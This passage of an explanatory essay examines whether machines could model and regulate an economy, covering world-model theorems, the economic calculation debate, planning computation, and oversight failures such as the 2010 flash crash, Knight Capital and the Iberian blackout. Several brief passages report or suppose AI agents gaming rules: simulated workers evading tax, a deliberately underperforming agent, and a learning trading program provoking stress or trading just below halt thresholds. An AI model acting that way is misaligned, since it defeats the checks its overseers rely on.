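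Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. The recovered probabilities had an average error of 0.17 for the least trained agents at depth 10, and 0.03 for the most trained at depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The experimenters had built an explicit model into each agent and hidden it from the procedure. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

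### Regulators that need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove a result about agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It would make the same choice whether two actions had success rates of 51 and 50 per cent or 99 and 1 per cent. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so even a perfect agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities, and nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from them.

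Control engineers reach a similar conclusion through their internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a regulator that has to cancel a certain type of disturbance exactly must contain a copy of whatever generates that disturbance, such as an oscillator for a regular wave. For a constant disturbance, *Regulation without calibration* (2025) gives the required model as only a single quantity that does not change.

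For example, a heating controller can keep a running total of how far the room has been below its target of 20°C. If someone leaves a window open, the total grows and the boiler's output rises with it until the room is back at 20°C. The total then stays at the value that keeps the boiler replacing the lost heat. The controller has learned only this number, which contains no information about windows and would be no use for controlling the room's lighting.

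A regulator with one target can therefore work without the kind of model that a planner for many goals needs. A grid controller may hold the frequency steadier than any person could while storing only a few numbers, whereas even a mediocre planner with long-range goals must contain a good deal of information about its surroundings. An inspector checking whether a system contains a world model would learn little from how well it does its job, and more from how many different goals it can reach and how many steps ahead.

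Neither result applies to a regulator with a single target for the next ten years, because it looks more than one step ahead but nobody can give it new goals. An earlier proof by Richens and Everitt, which Richens and colleagues summarise, may come closer. It shows that agents that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in their environment must have learned a model of that environment's causes and effects. A regulator that kept unemployment low through wars, droughts and banking crises might need such a model even though it had only one target.

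### Reading the model from outside

Supervisors could also use the series of bets for oversight. They need only give the agent goals and watch its first action, so the method works even if the manufacturer keeps the software secret. It could help with today's AI agents because it tests what the whole system does, without requiring supervisors to find the parts of its world model. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), those parts in systems built on language models are usually scattered across prompts, model weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect or update.

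Richens and colleagues point out that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-range goals, which is where they expect the most serious safety problems. If the agent is also assumed to act consistently on its own model of the world, right or wrong, the method recovers that model, and supervisors could compare it with the facts to find the agent's mistakes.

In practice, a regulator built for one fixed target cannot accept the bets. The method also fails if an agent deliberately chooses badly, because the proof assumes that it is competent at the bets. And the number of questions grows very quickly with the size of the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. If the questioner halves the range of *k* each time, a bet on 100 attempts takes about seven questions per probability, or 14,000 in all. But a thousand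 firms that can each be open or closed have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, a number with more than 300 digits. Richens and colleagues leave methods for larger environments to future work.

Supervisors could use a recovered model to predict what follows from each action, but not to learn why the agent chose the one it did. Investigators of a financial crisis would also want to know what would have happened in that particular case if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even an exact list of the model's probabilities does not, in general, settle this.

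### What a model does not imply

A system can contain a great deal of information and make little use of it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that requiring a world model for reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. A computer can solve a logic puzzle without any model of the physical world, and a weather model can predict storms without planning anything. Richens and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own theorem, which proves that the information is present in the agent's choices but not that the agent uses it to plan.

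Their theorem also assumes an agent that is already good at a wide range of long tasks, which many people would call intelligent. It shows what such an agent must contain, but not that getting better at regulating one thing will produce one. A thermostat does not become a planner by keeping the temperature steadier; engineers would have to give it more goals and a longer horizon. They would have good reasons to do so in an economy, because governments want low unemployment, stable prices and secure supplies all at once, and the right policy this year depends on the next ten years.

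A world model does not give a system goals of its own. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, someone else supplies every goal, and the same model serves them all. The model can therefore be used for good or bad purposes, which is one reason to keep control of who sets the goals.

The proofs do not establish whether a regulator is aware. Nayebi shows that an agent facing a changing mixture of tasks must keep track of which conditions apply. He compares the internal variables that do this to emotions, but only in their role in guiding behaviour, and he makes no claims about consciousness. A world model may allow a system to predict that its operators will override it, but whether it resists them depends on its goals.

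### Why an economy does not fit the theorem

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can see the complete state, and that it can reach any state from any other. An economy fits these assumptions badly. A regulator sees only what firms and households report. People change their behaviour, partly in reaction to the regulator, as Dubarle noted in 1948. Some changes are irreversible, but the proof requires the agent to return to exactly the same state many times.

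*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals in this version refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent cannot see, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. The proof also lets the agent move at random until it reaches the right state. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow, as agents in an economy usually are.

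Nayebi requires competence on average instead of competence at every goal, and also allows for things the agent cannot see. The tasks in the test then determine what the agent must model. If nobody tests a regulator on a collapse of foreign trade, the theorem does not imply that it has a model of one.

Another extension deals with hidden conditions. Prices may rise quickly because people are spending more or because the harvest has failed, and the two cases can call for different policies even if the latest price figures are identical. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent which does nearly as well as possible in both cases must keep something in memory that tells them apart. This setting is closer to an economy, but it assumes that the hidden condition stays the same throughout each episode. In a real economy, a boom can turn into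 a shortage while the regulator is still responding to the boom.

There is therefore no proof that a machine must contain an accurate model of a real economy to regulate it well. The theorem is still useful in reverse. Richens and colleagues argue that where nobody can learn how an environment behaves, no agent can reliably reach long-range goals in it, and they expect this limit to be tighter in realistic environments than in their simple one. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, Crutchfield writes that complex systems are inherently hard to predict, partly because of chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. If an economy is too unpredictable for anyone to model far ahead, no machine can reliably steer it towards whatever distant goal its owners choose.

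## Whether a whole economy can be modelled and run in real time

Some people fear a machine that runs an economy, but many economists have denied that one could exist. Their arguments come from the economic calculation debate, a dispute over socialism that began in the 1920s. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened it by arguing that planners need prices to compare costs, and that meaningful prices for land and machinery arise only when private owners trade them. Friedrich Hayek, also an Austrian, later argued that no planner could know enough to run an economy, an objection that depends less on who owns land and machinery.

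### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody has all the information needed to find the best use of a society's resources. He concedes that if someone did, the problem would be one of pure logic. But much of this information is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such knowledge is useful only if these people make the decisions themselves or actively help make them.

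Hayek thought that statistics could not give a central office this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. The totals also hide the small adjustments people keep making, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Output may look steady from month to month only because of these adjustments.

Prices let people coordinate without collecting all this knowledge in one place. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and users use less tin or switch to substitutes without needing to know which event happened. Hayek compares a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials.

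Part of this argument is now out of date. A retailer can record every sale separately instead of only the total, and Gmeiner and Harper point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* that phones and factory software already gather much of what a planner would want. They equate Hayek's local knowledge with what Michael Polanyi later called tacit knowledge, but the two are not quite the same. A sensor can report that a ship is half empty, which is local knowledge but not tacit. Tacit knowledge in the strict sense, such as a mechanic's feel for a failing engine, cannot be put into words, and a machine would have to learn it separately.

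Gmeiner and Harper expect reliable data to be harder to get than complete data. A planner's decisions change what firms produce, which changes the next batch of data. One wrong figure for steel can therefore lead to wrong orders for cars, and then to wrong figures for everything that carmakers buy. Private firms make mistakes too, and only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. But a firm that keeps losing money closes, and a planning system would need an equally effective way to find its failures.

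### Lange's computer and Glushkov's network

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that socialist planners find prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left unsold. This was his answer to Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who had argued that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer "in less than a second".

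Lange regarded the market as an old computing device, a control loop that removes gaps between supply and demand. He thought it a poor one because it is slow, can swing back and forth without settling, and makes some people richer and others poorer with each price change. He still wanted to keep it for consumer goods, and he admitted that some economic problems would be too complex for any computer.

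Lange's reply deals with solving the equations, which Hayek had set aside in 1945 as the easier part. Lange's older scheme is a better answer to Hayek. When a shop raises the price of shoes and the queue gets shorter, the customers have supplied information that nobody had to collect in advance. A computer solving the equations would first need to know how many shoes people would buy at each price.

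The Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov wanted to gather the data automatically. From 1962 he promoted a national computer network, later known by the Russian initials OGAS, with a main centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in other cities and up to 20,000 local terminals. He also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments. The finance ministry opposed him, and in 1970 the Politburo declined to build the full network. Ministries kept installing their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. Officials stopped the project for political reasons, so its failure is weak evidence that it could not have worked. The much smaller Cybersyn never had real-time data either.

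### The cost of computing a plan

In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, a rival defeats Glushkov's scheme with a paper calculating that the best available machine would need about a hundred million years to run it. That paper is fictional, but Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) gives a real estimate for a modern computer.

He considered linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed for planning production. A linear program looks for the quantities with the highest total value that stay within given limits, such as the wool and labour available for making coats. It assumes that twice the output always takes twice the inputs. For *n* quantities and *m* limits, the best general guarantee Shalizi knew of was a number of arithmetic steps proportional to

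(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If there are about as many limits as quantities, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5. Accepting a larger error hardly helps, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different quantities, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the computing time grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, from one second to roughly a thousand years. Publishing only the best prices and leaving the rest to firms would not help, since as far as anyone knew those prices are as hard to compute as the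 plan.

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an algorithm in November 2026 that settled one of the main open questions about linear programming. With older methods, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps grows with the number of digits in the data, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that its number of steps is limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, however many digits the numbers have. That power could be higher or lower than 3.5, so a strongly polynomial algorithm would not necessarily take less than the thousand years Shalizi estimated.

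First-order methods, another kind of algorithm, have done more to weaken Shalizi's estimate. They take many steps, each requiring little computation, mostly to multiply the table of coefficients by a list of numbers. They work well when most of the table is zeros. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tested such a method on 11 very large problems, using one machine with a limit of six days. The method solved eight to within 1 per cent of the best value. A leading commercial program of the type Shalizi had in mind solved three and ran out of memory on the rest.

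Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) then spread the work over many graphics processors in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*. Their largest problem had 13.6 billion quantities, slightly more than Shalizi's, and 76 processors solved it in 32 minutes, not counting data preparation.

The problem that Deza and colleagues generated artificially, a set of goods moving through a network, was easier than planning an economy. It had only about 2 million limits, and each quantity appeared in three of them on average. A plan that balanced supply and demand for every product in every place would have billions of limits. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. A Mediterranean shipping problem with 208 million quantities took 97 minutes on two processors, but Deza and colleagues did not solve a heating problem with only 32 million.

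Small errors can also matter. Applegate and colleagues describe a model of the Irish power grid for which another first-order program, at its default accuracy, returned a cost more than 13 per cent below the true optimum.

Computing time is no longer a strong reason to think planning impossible, although nobody has solved a realistic plan for a whole economy. Shalizi had other objections that faster computers do not remove. Factories and flights have fixed costs, which break the assumption that twice the output takes twice the inputs, and no general method solves such problems quickly. Managers also lie to planners about what they have and what they can produce, and Shalizi knew of "no good mathematical way" to deal with that.

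Someone also has to decide how many towels a coat is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials or software would have to fill in the details, which also involve choices about what matters. Gmeiner and Harper likewise think that AI makes planning more of a political problem than a computing one. Chin and colleagues define control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, voters could lose much of their control over a planning machine even if it worked perfectly, because they could not say what they wanted in enough detail.

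### When people respond to the regulator

Even a planner with perfect data about the past would have trouble predicting what people will do after a change of policy. The American economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the statistical models governments then used, and economists call it the Lucas critique. In the older data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. One explanation is that firms mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods, and hired more people. If a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms learn to expect it and stop making the mistake, so the pattern disappears.

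Lucas's remedy, which is hard for a regulator to apply, was to model what people want and expect, since these should change less than their habits when policy changes.

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues mathematically analysed a closely related problem that they called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. They asked what happens if a forecaster keeps retraining on the data that its last forecast produced.

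Suppose an agency forecasts the price of wheat at the next harvest. A high forecast leads farmers to plant more, which lowers the price. Let the actual price in euros per tonne be 300 − 0.5*f*, where *f* is the forecast. A forecast of 200 would then be exactly right. If the agency starts with a forecast of 240, the price is 180. If it then uses each price as its next forecast, the following prices are 210, 195 and 202.5, and the forecasts approach 200.

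If farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 440 − 1.2*f*, a forecast of 200 would still come true. But if the agency starts with a forecast of 240, the price is 152, then about 258, 131 and 283. Each retraining makes the error 1.2 times as large.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the prediction, and γ and β describe the shape of the penalty for errors. If the agency minimises the squared error of its wheat forecast, γ/β equals 1, so retraining is safe with a response of 0.5 but not with 1.2.

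Markets can behave in the same way without a forecasting agency if farmers expect last year's price to continue. Economists call the resulting swings cobweb cycles, and Lange listed them among the market's faults. An agency can avoid them by using the average of its last forecast and the last price as its next forecast. In the second example, its forecasts then go from 240 to 196 and then to 200.4. But this works only while the farmers' response to the forecasts stays the same, and according to Lucas that response may change once they understand what the agency is doing.

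A stable forecast can still be a bad one. If a bank's software predicts that people in some district will default, the bank may charge them such high interest that they do. The predictions then look accurate, so retraining the software does not correct them.

### What exists in 2025 and 2026

The experiments closest to a governing machine take place in very small simulated economies. In the *AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, while another learning program sets their income tax. In the main experiment, with four workers, the learned tax scored 16 per cent higher than a standard formula from economics on a measure that multiplies equality by productivity. The workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. The *LLM Economist*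 (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, uses language models as the tax planner and up to 100 workers. In both, the researchers wrote the rules of the economy and chose the goal. Hayek and Shalizi thought nobody could do either for a real economy.

Central banks forecast real economies, but people still set the policy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a model called GDPNow, which revises its estimate of American growth for the current quarter as new statistics come out. Between 19 February and 3 March 2025, the estimate went from growth at an annual rate of 2.3 per cent to a fall of 2.8 per cent, largely because companies had increased imports in anticipation of new tariffs. Part of the increase was gold, which appears in the trade figures but mostly does not count towards GDP. The bank's economists, who knew how the statistics treated gold, added a version of the model that corrected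 for it. The first official figure was a fall of 0.3 per cent. An automatic regulator acting on the uncorrected estimate might have tried to counter a deep recession that was not happening.

Machines have much more power within single industries. Ride-hailing companies use software to set fares and assign drivers within seconds, and the drivers respond to it. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington described how they manipulated the software by all switching off their apps shortly before flights landed, waiting for the apparent shortage to push up fares, and then switching them on again.

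Such systems are also becoming easier to build. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models standard problems in managing stock, controlling queues and choosing which products to offer. In the harder version, a model was given only a general description and had to write an algorithm before it had access to any test cases. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the problems with a single untuned prompt. Each problem came with a stated goal and a description of how the system behaves, which companies can often provide for a warehouse.

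Shalizi expected planning to succeed in limited areas like these, because profit gives a firm a clear, narrow goal. Hayek's objection also has little force here. A program that sets one company's prices is much like his "man on the spot", because it has detailed data on its own small part of the economy and gets information about the rest through prices. Machines could therefore make most of an economy's routine decisions without anyone building a central planner.

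People might find such an economy as hard to redirect as one run by Lem's Black Box. In *Control*, Mueller objects to picturing society as a ship with a steersman, because society consists of many people and organisations with different aims. If programs made most of their decisions, a government that wanted a different result would have no single target to change or machine to stop. If it ordered landlords to switch off their rent-setting software, lenders' programs might react to the change in rents by offering less credit for new flats, and builders' programs might then order less cement. Each program would be doing its job correctly, but none would contain a model of the housing shortage that followed.

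## How speed and complexity shut out human supervisors

Programs that react to one another, like those setting rents and credit, already trade shares and balance power grids, where failures can develop within minutes or seconds. Investigators have reconstructed three such failures in detail: the flash crash on American markets on 6 May 2010, the runaway orders of the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Modern AI caused none of them. The trading programs mostly followed rules that programmers had written, and the Iberian grid failed through relays, manual switches and badly chosen settings. But the supervisors lacked time and a suitable response, and both would matter just as much with a more intelligent machine.

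### The time budget

Sienicki and Sienicki's four stages of intervention each take time. An intervention succeeds only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*

where *T* is the time from the start of the fault until the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose a pump is filling a tank that will overflow in 10 minutes. The operator notices after 4 minutes, needs 3 to find the cause and 1 to decide what to do, and then walks for 3 minutes to the valve. The tank overflows, although no single step was especially slow. Wiener's driver, who sees the wall too late to brake, has used up the whole budget on detection.

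A faster operator would help, and so would a bigger tank, which increases *T*. A float switch that cuts off the pump when the water reaches a certain height would help more, because whoever installed it has already decided when the pump should stop, and it works without anyone finding out why the tank is too full.

*T* also depends on what people can undo afterwards. They can't undo a blackout, for example, but an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price.

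### The law of requisite variety

A supervisor with plenty of time may still have no response that fits the fault. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many different outcomes will remain when a regulator has only a few responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

*V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) the variety of the regulator's responses, and *V*(*E*) the variety of the outcomes. *K* stands for buffering, which reduces variety without any action, as when thick walls even out the temperature of a house. All four are measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so two possibilities equal 1 bit and eight equal 3 bits.

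Suppose a machine can develop eight different faults, there is no buffering, and the supervisor can only leave the machine on or switch it off. The letters in the table stand for the outcomes.

| Fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| Switch off | B | A | D | C | F | E | H | G |

If the supervisor leaves the machine on after every odd-numbered fault and switches it off after every even-numbered one, only A, C, E and G ever occur. Four outcomes are 2 bits, which equals the 3 bits for the eight faults minus the 1 bit for the two responses. No strategy can leave fewer than four outcomes, because the outcomes within each row are all different and so each outcome can follow from at most two of the eight faults, one for each response. If only A is acceptable, the supervisor can achieve it after only two of the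 eight faults. To achieve it every time, the supervisor would need at least eight different responses to choose from.

The result depends on the outcomes within each row being different, which is often not the case with a real off switch. If switching off always left the machine idle and harmless, the bottom row would contain the same letter eight times. The switch would then deal with every fault, and the supervisor would not need to know which one had occurred. An off switch is therefore enough if engineers have made "off" a safe state; otherwise it adds only one bit to the supervisor's control.

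The law gives only a minimum. A supervisor who cannot tell fault 1 from fault 2 will do worse than the formula allows, because the available information limits how well anyone can select a response, as Principia Cybernetica Web's shorter entry, *Law of Requisite Variety*, explains. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are, so all four that remain might be tolerable.

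Chin and colleagues treat too little reaction time as a kind of insufficient variety. This makes sense, since a response that would arrive too late is not really available. For example, a control room may have hundreds of switches but none that anyone can use within 20 seconds.

### The flash crash of 2010

At 14:32 on 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to a joint report by the two US market authorities, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

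Berman (2010), who worked on the investigation as an SEC adviser, describes it in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. That morning there were orders to buy about 100,000 contracts. By 14:40 there were orders for 15,000, and about four minutes later for only 1,000. The price fell by 5 per cent in five minutes.

At 14:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, according to IFM (2011), an institute for the American futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The price had just reached its lowest point of the day, and it soon began to rise. The market recovered because buyers returned, even though the selling program was still running and sold about half of its contracts after 14:45, during the recovery. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single event cannot prove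 it.

Individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover, and some traded for a penny or less. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent, and too few traders wanted to buy them even at that price. A minute later they reached their low, down 36 per cent. They then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

Traders saw at once that prices were falling, but took too long to diagnose why. They told the investigators that they could not tell whether the prices were real or a fault in the data. They could not trade on faulty data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real. Many firms therefore traded less or stopped. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed the buyers who could have ended the fall.

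The investigators needed about three months to assemble the data on share orders. Even then, they worked mostly minute by minute, because people who knew the data had warned them that nobody could reconstruct events to the millisecond. Berman wondered whether trading had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could still follow their own part in it.

At the time, no rule paused trading in a single share across all exchanges, so share prices recovered only as traders came back. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 per cent above or below the shares' values shortly before, which reversed some of the harm that people had been too slow to prevent.

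### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, it was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the part of Power Peg that counted the shares it had already traded, and nobody had retested the function. The new software used the same signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

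On 1 August, 212 customer orders with this signal reached the eighth server. Power Peg no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

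Knight could have detected the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly find the cause. The monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, and it gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

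While the orders continued, the technology team tried to repair the system. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

The staff could have stopped the losses without a correct diagnosis by disconnecting the servers from the market and looking for the fault afterwards. The decisive failure was therefore in their decision-making, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the servers would have cost far less than letting them run. They handled only a little over 1 per cent of American share trading, and other brokers could probably have taken the customers' orders.

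Knight eventually had to stop the orders manually because it had no automatic control to do so. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the servers from sending orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at $2 million could have stopped the orders almost immediately, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

### The Iberian blackout

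Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power flows in the Spanish and Portuguese grid began to swing back and forth, first for five minutes and then, from 12:19, for another three. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They reconnected ten high-voltage lines, cut exports to France, and switched off some of the coils that hold the voltage down (Bialek 2026, *Iberian blackout*). These measures stopped the swings, but they all raised the voltage as well.

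Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work. The voltage rises when some equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Lines absorb it when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so spreading less power over more lines raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose again.

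That happened from 12:32:00, when large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Protective relays then began to disconnect generators because the voltage was too high, and every generator they disconnected raised the voltage for the others. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the timings:

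- **12:32:57:** a transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- **12:33:16:** 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces.
- **12:33:19:** the peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers.
- **12:33:21:** the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected.

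The whole sequence took 24 seconds. The final report, in an extract reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), records that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

In the Spanish outage, the operators already knew that they needed more control over the voltage, but acting took too long. They had asked for more thermal power stations, but the fastest needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). They had also asked Portugal to accept less power, but its operator could agree to do so only from 12:45 at the earliest. The quickest remedy was to switch the coils back on. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was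 in use, but staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have enough time.

pv magazine reports that the operators also could not see in real time how far the generators were falling short of the reactive power the grid needed.

The automatic defences were fast enough, but they were designed for a different fault. Cutting off customers is the right response when there is too little generation and the frequency is falling. This time, high voltage had caused the fall by disconnecting generators. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so cutting customers off raised the voltage further and more generators disconnected. In Ashby's terms, the defence plan had a response to a shortage of power but none to a rapid rise in voltage, and acting sooner would not have supplied one.

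Nothing stopped the collapse within the peninsula. Relays disconnected its grid from France's, and the rest of Europe kept its power. Some areas of Portugal had no electricity for 12 hours, and some areas of Spain had none for 16.

### Decisions made in advance

People can still control machines that are faster than they are, as they do when they use governors to regulate turbines. With a trading halt or a protective relay, people decide what should happen in advance, when they have time to think, and a machine carries out the decision.

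After each of the three failures, the authorities wanted more automatic protection. In 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Berman reports that this happened to about a dozen shares in the first few months. Exchanges later replaced the trial with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. The SEC criticised Knight for not connecting its financial limits to its servers. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts that the European panel recommended automatic switching for the coils. The panel also recommended defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

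Portugal had made a better decision in advance by requiring wind and solar plants to help control voltage automatically. Bialek reports that Portugal's grid had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought it down. The blackout is therefore evidence against Spain's settings, but not against automatic grid control.

Preset limits work best when a machine can measure the harm directly and stopping is safe for a while. Both conditions held for the E-Mini. The exchange's computers could measure the harm without data on who was selling or why, and five seconds without trading did little damage. The second condition does not hold for a national grid, which an operator cannot pause for five seconds while people think.

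### When preset limits fail

Preset limits can fail when different people set them separately. The relays in Spain protected each plant from damage, which was reasonable for its owner, but together they turned a high voltage into a blackout. The European panel found that some were set to act at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and that some acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

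Trading firms had a similar problem in 2010. Many had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times and in different ways. Berman compares this to a stadium where everyone can see if the whole crowd sits or stands, but some people can't see if only half of it stands.

Common rules do not fully solve this problem. On 24 August 2015 the E-Mini fell by 5 per cent and reached a preset limit before the stock market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* describes how trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. At 9:30 the largest fund that tracks the same index opened 5.2 per cent below its previous close. The pause gave people time but did not remove their reasons for selling. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Traders find it harder to value a fund when trading is paused in the fund but not in the shares it holds, or the reverse.

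Testing each machine separately does not reveal such problems. Ten programs that each either buy or sell have 20 individual states to test, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A supervisor who wanted a different response to each combination would need 10 bits of variety. Many combinations are harmless or equivalent, but people may not know which ones until something goes wrong.

Limits also go out of date. Spanish and French operators successfully countered the swings with a procedure based on long experience. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, concludes that operators should check established procedures for side effects as the grid changes. Bialek argues that Spain added wind and solar power quickly without adapting its controls enough.

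The people who set the limits therefore have limited time too, though they have months instead of seconds, to learn from one failure before the next. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did. According to Power Magazine, the European panel found that the Iberian blackout had much the same root causes as a grid failure in south-eastern Europe in 2024.

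### Trading programs that learn

A program that learns can change its behaviour after people have set its limits. Some limits still work, such as a $2 million cut-off, which stops a program's orders whether an old function or a newly learned strategy produced them. Rules that rely on the program behaving as expected are less reliable. For example, software that looks for known forms of market manipulation may miss one that a program has discovered by trial and error. Limits on individual firms also do little to restrict total sales if many programs learn to sell at the same moment.

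The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to hold similar positions and to act alike under stress, which would make price swings larger. It also said that a program might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely, without its managers intending or knowing it. The committee presented this as a possibility rather than something it had observed. A trading halt could still interrupt the resulting fall in prices. But if the program also learned how halts work, it could trade just below the threshold for a halt, or sell early because it expected one.

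Authorities know little about how close markets are to this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI and lacked comparable data. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had advised authorities and exchanges to consider whether AI trading called for new or modified trading halts. To set the thresholds for these halts, they would need to know how AI programs behave in a crisis, but much of their evidence comes from crises in which simpler programs did the trading.

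## Why people put in charge of automation stop checking it

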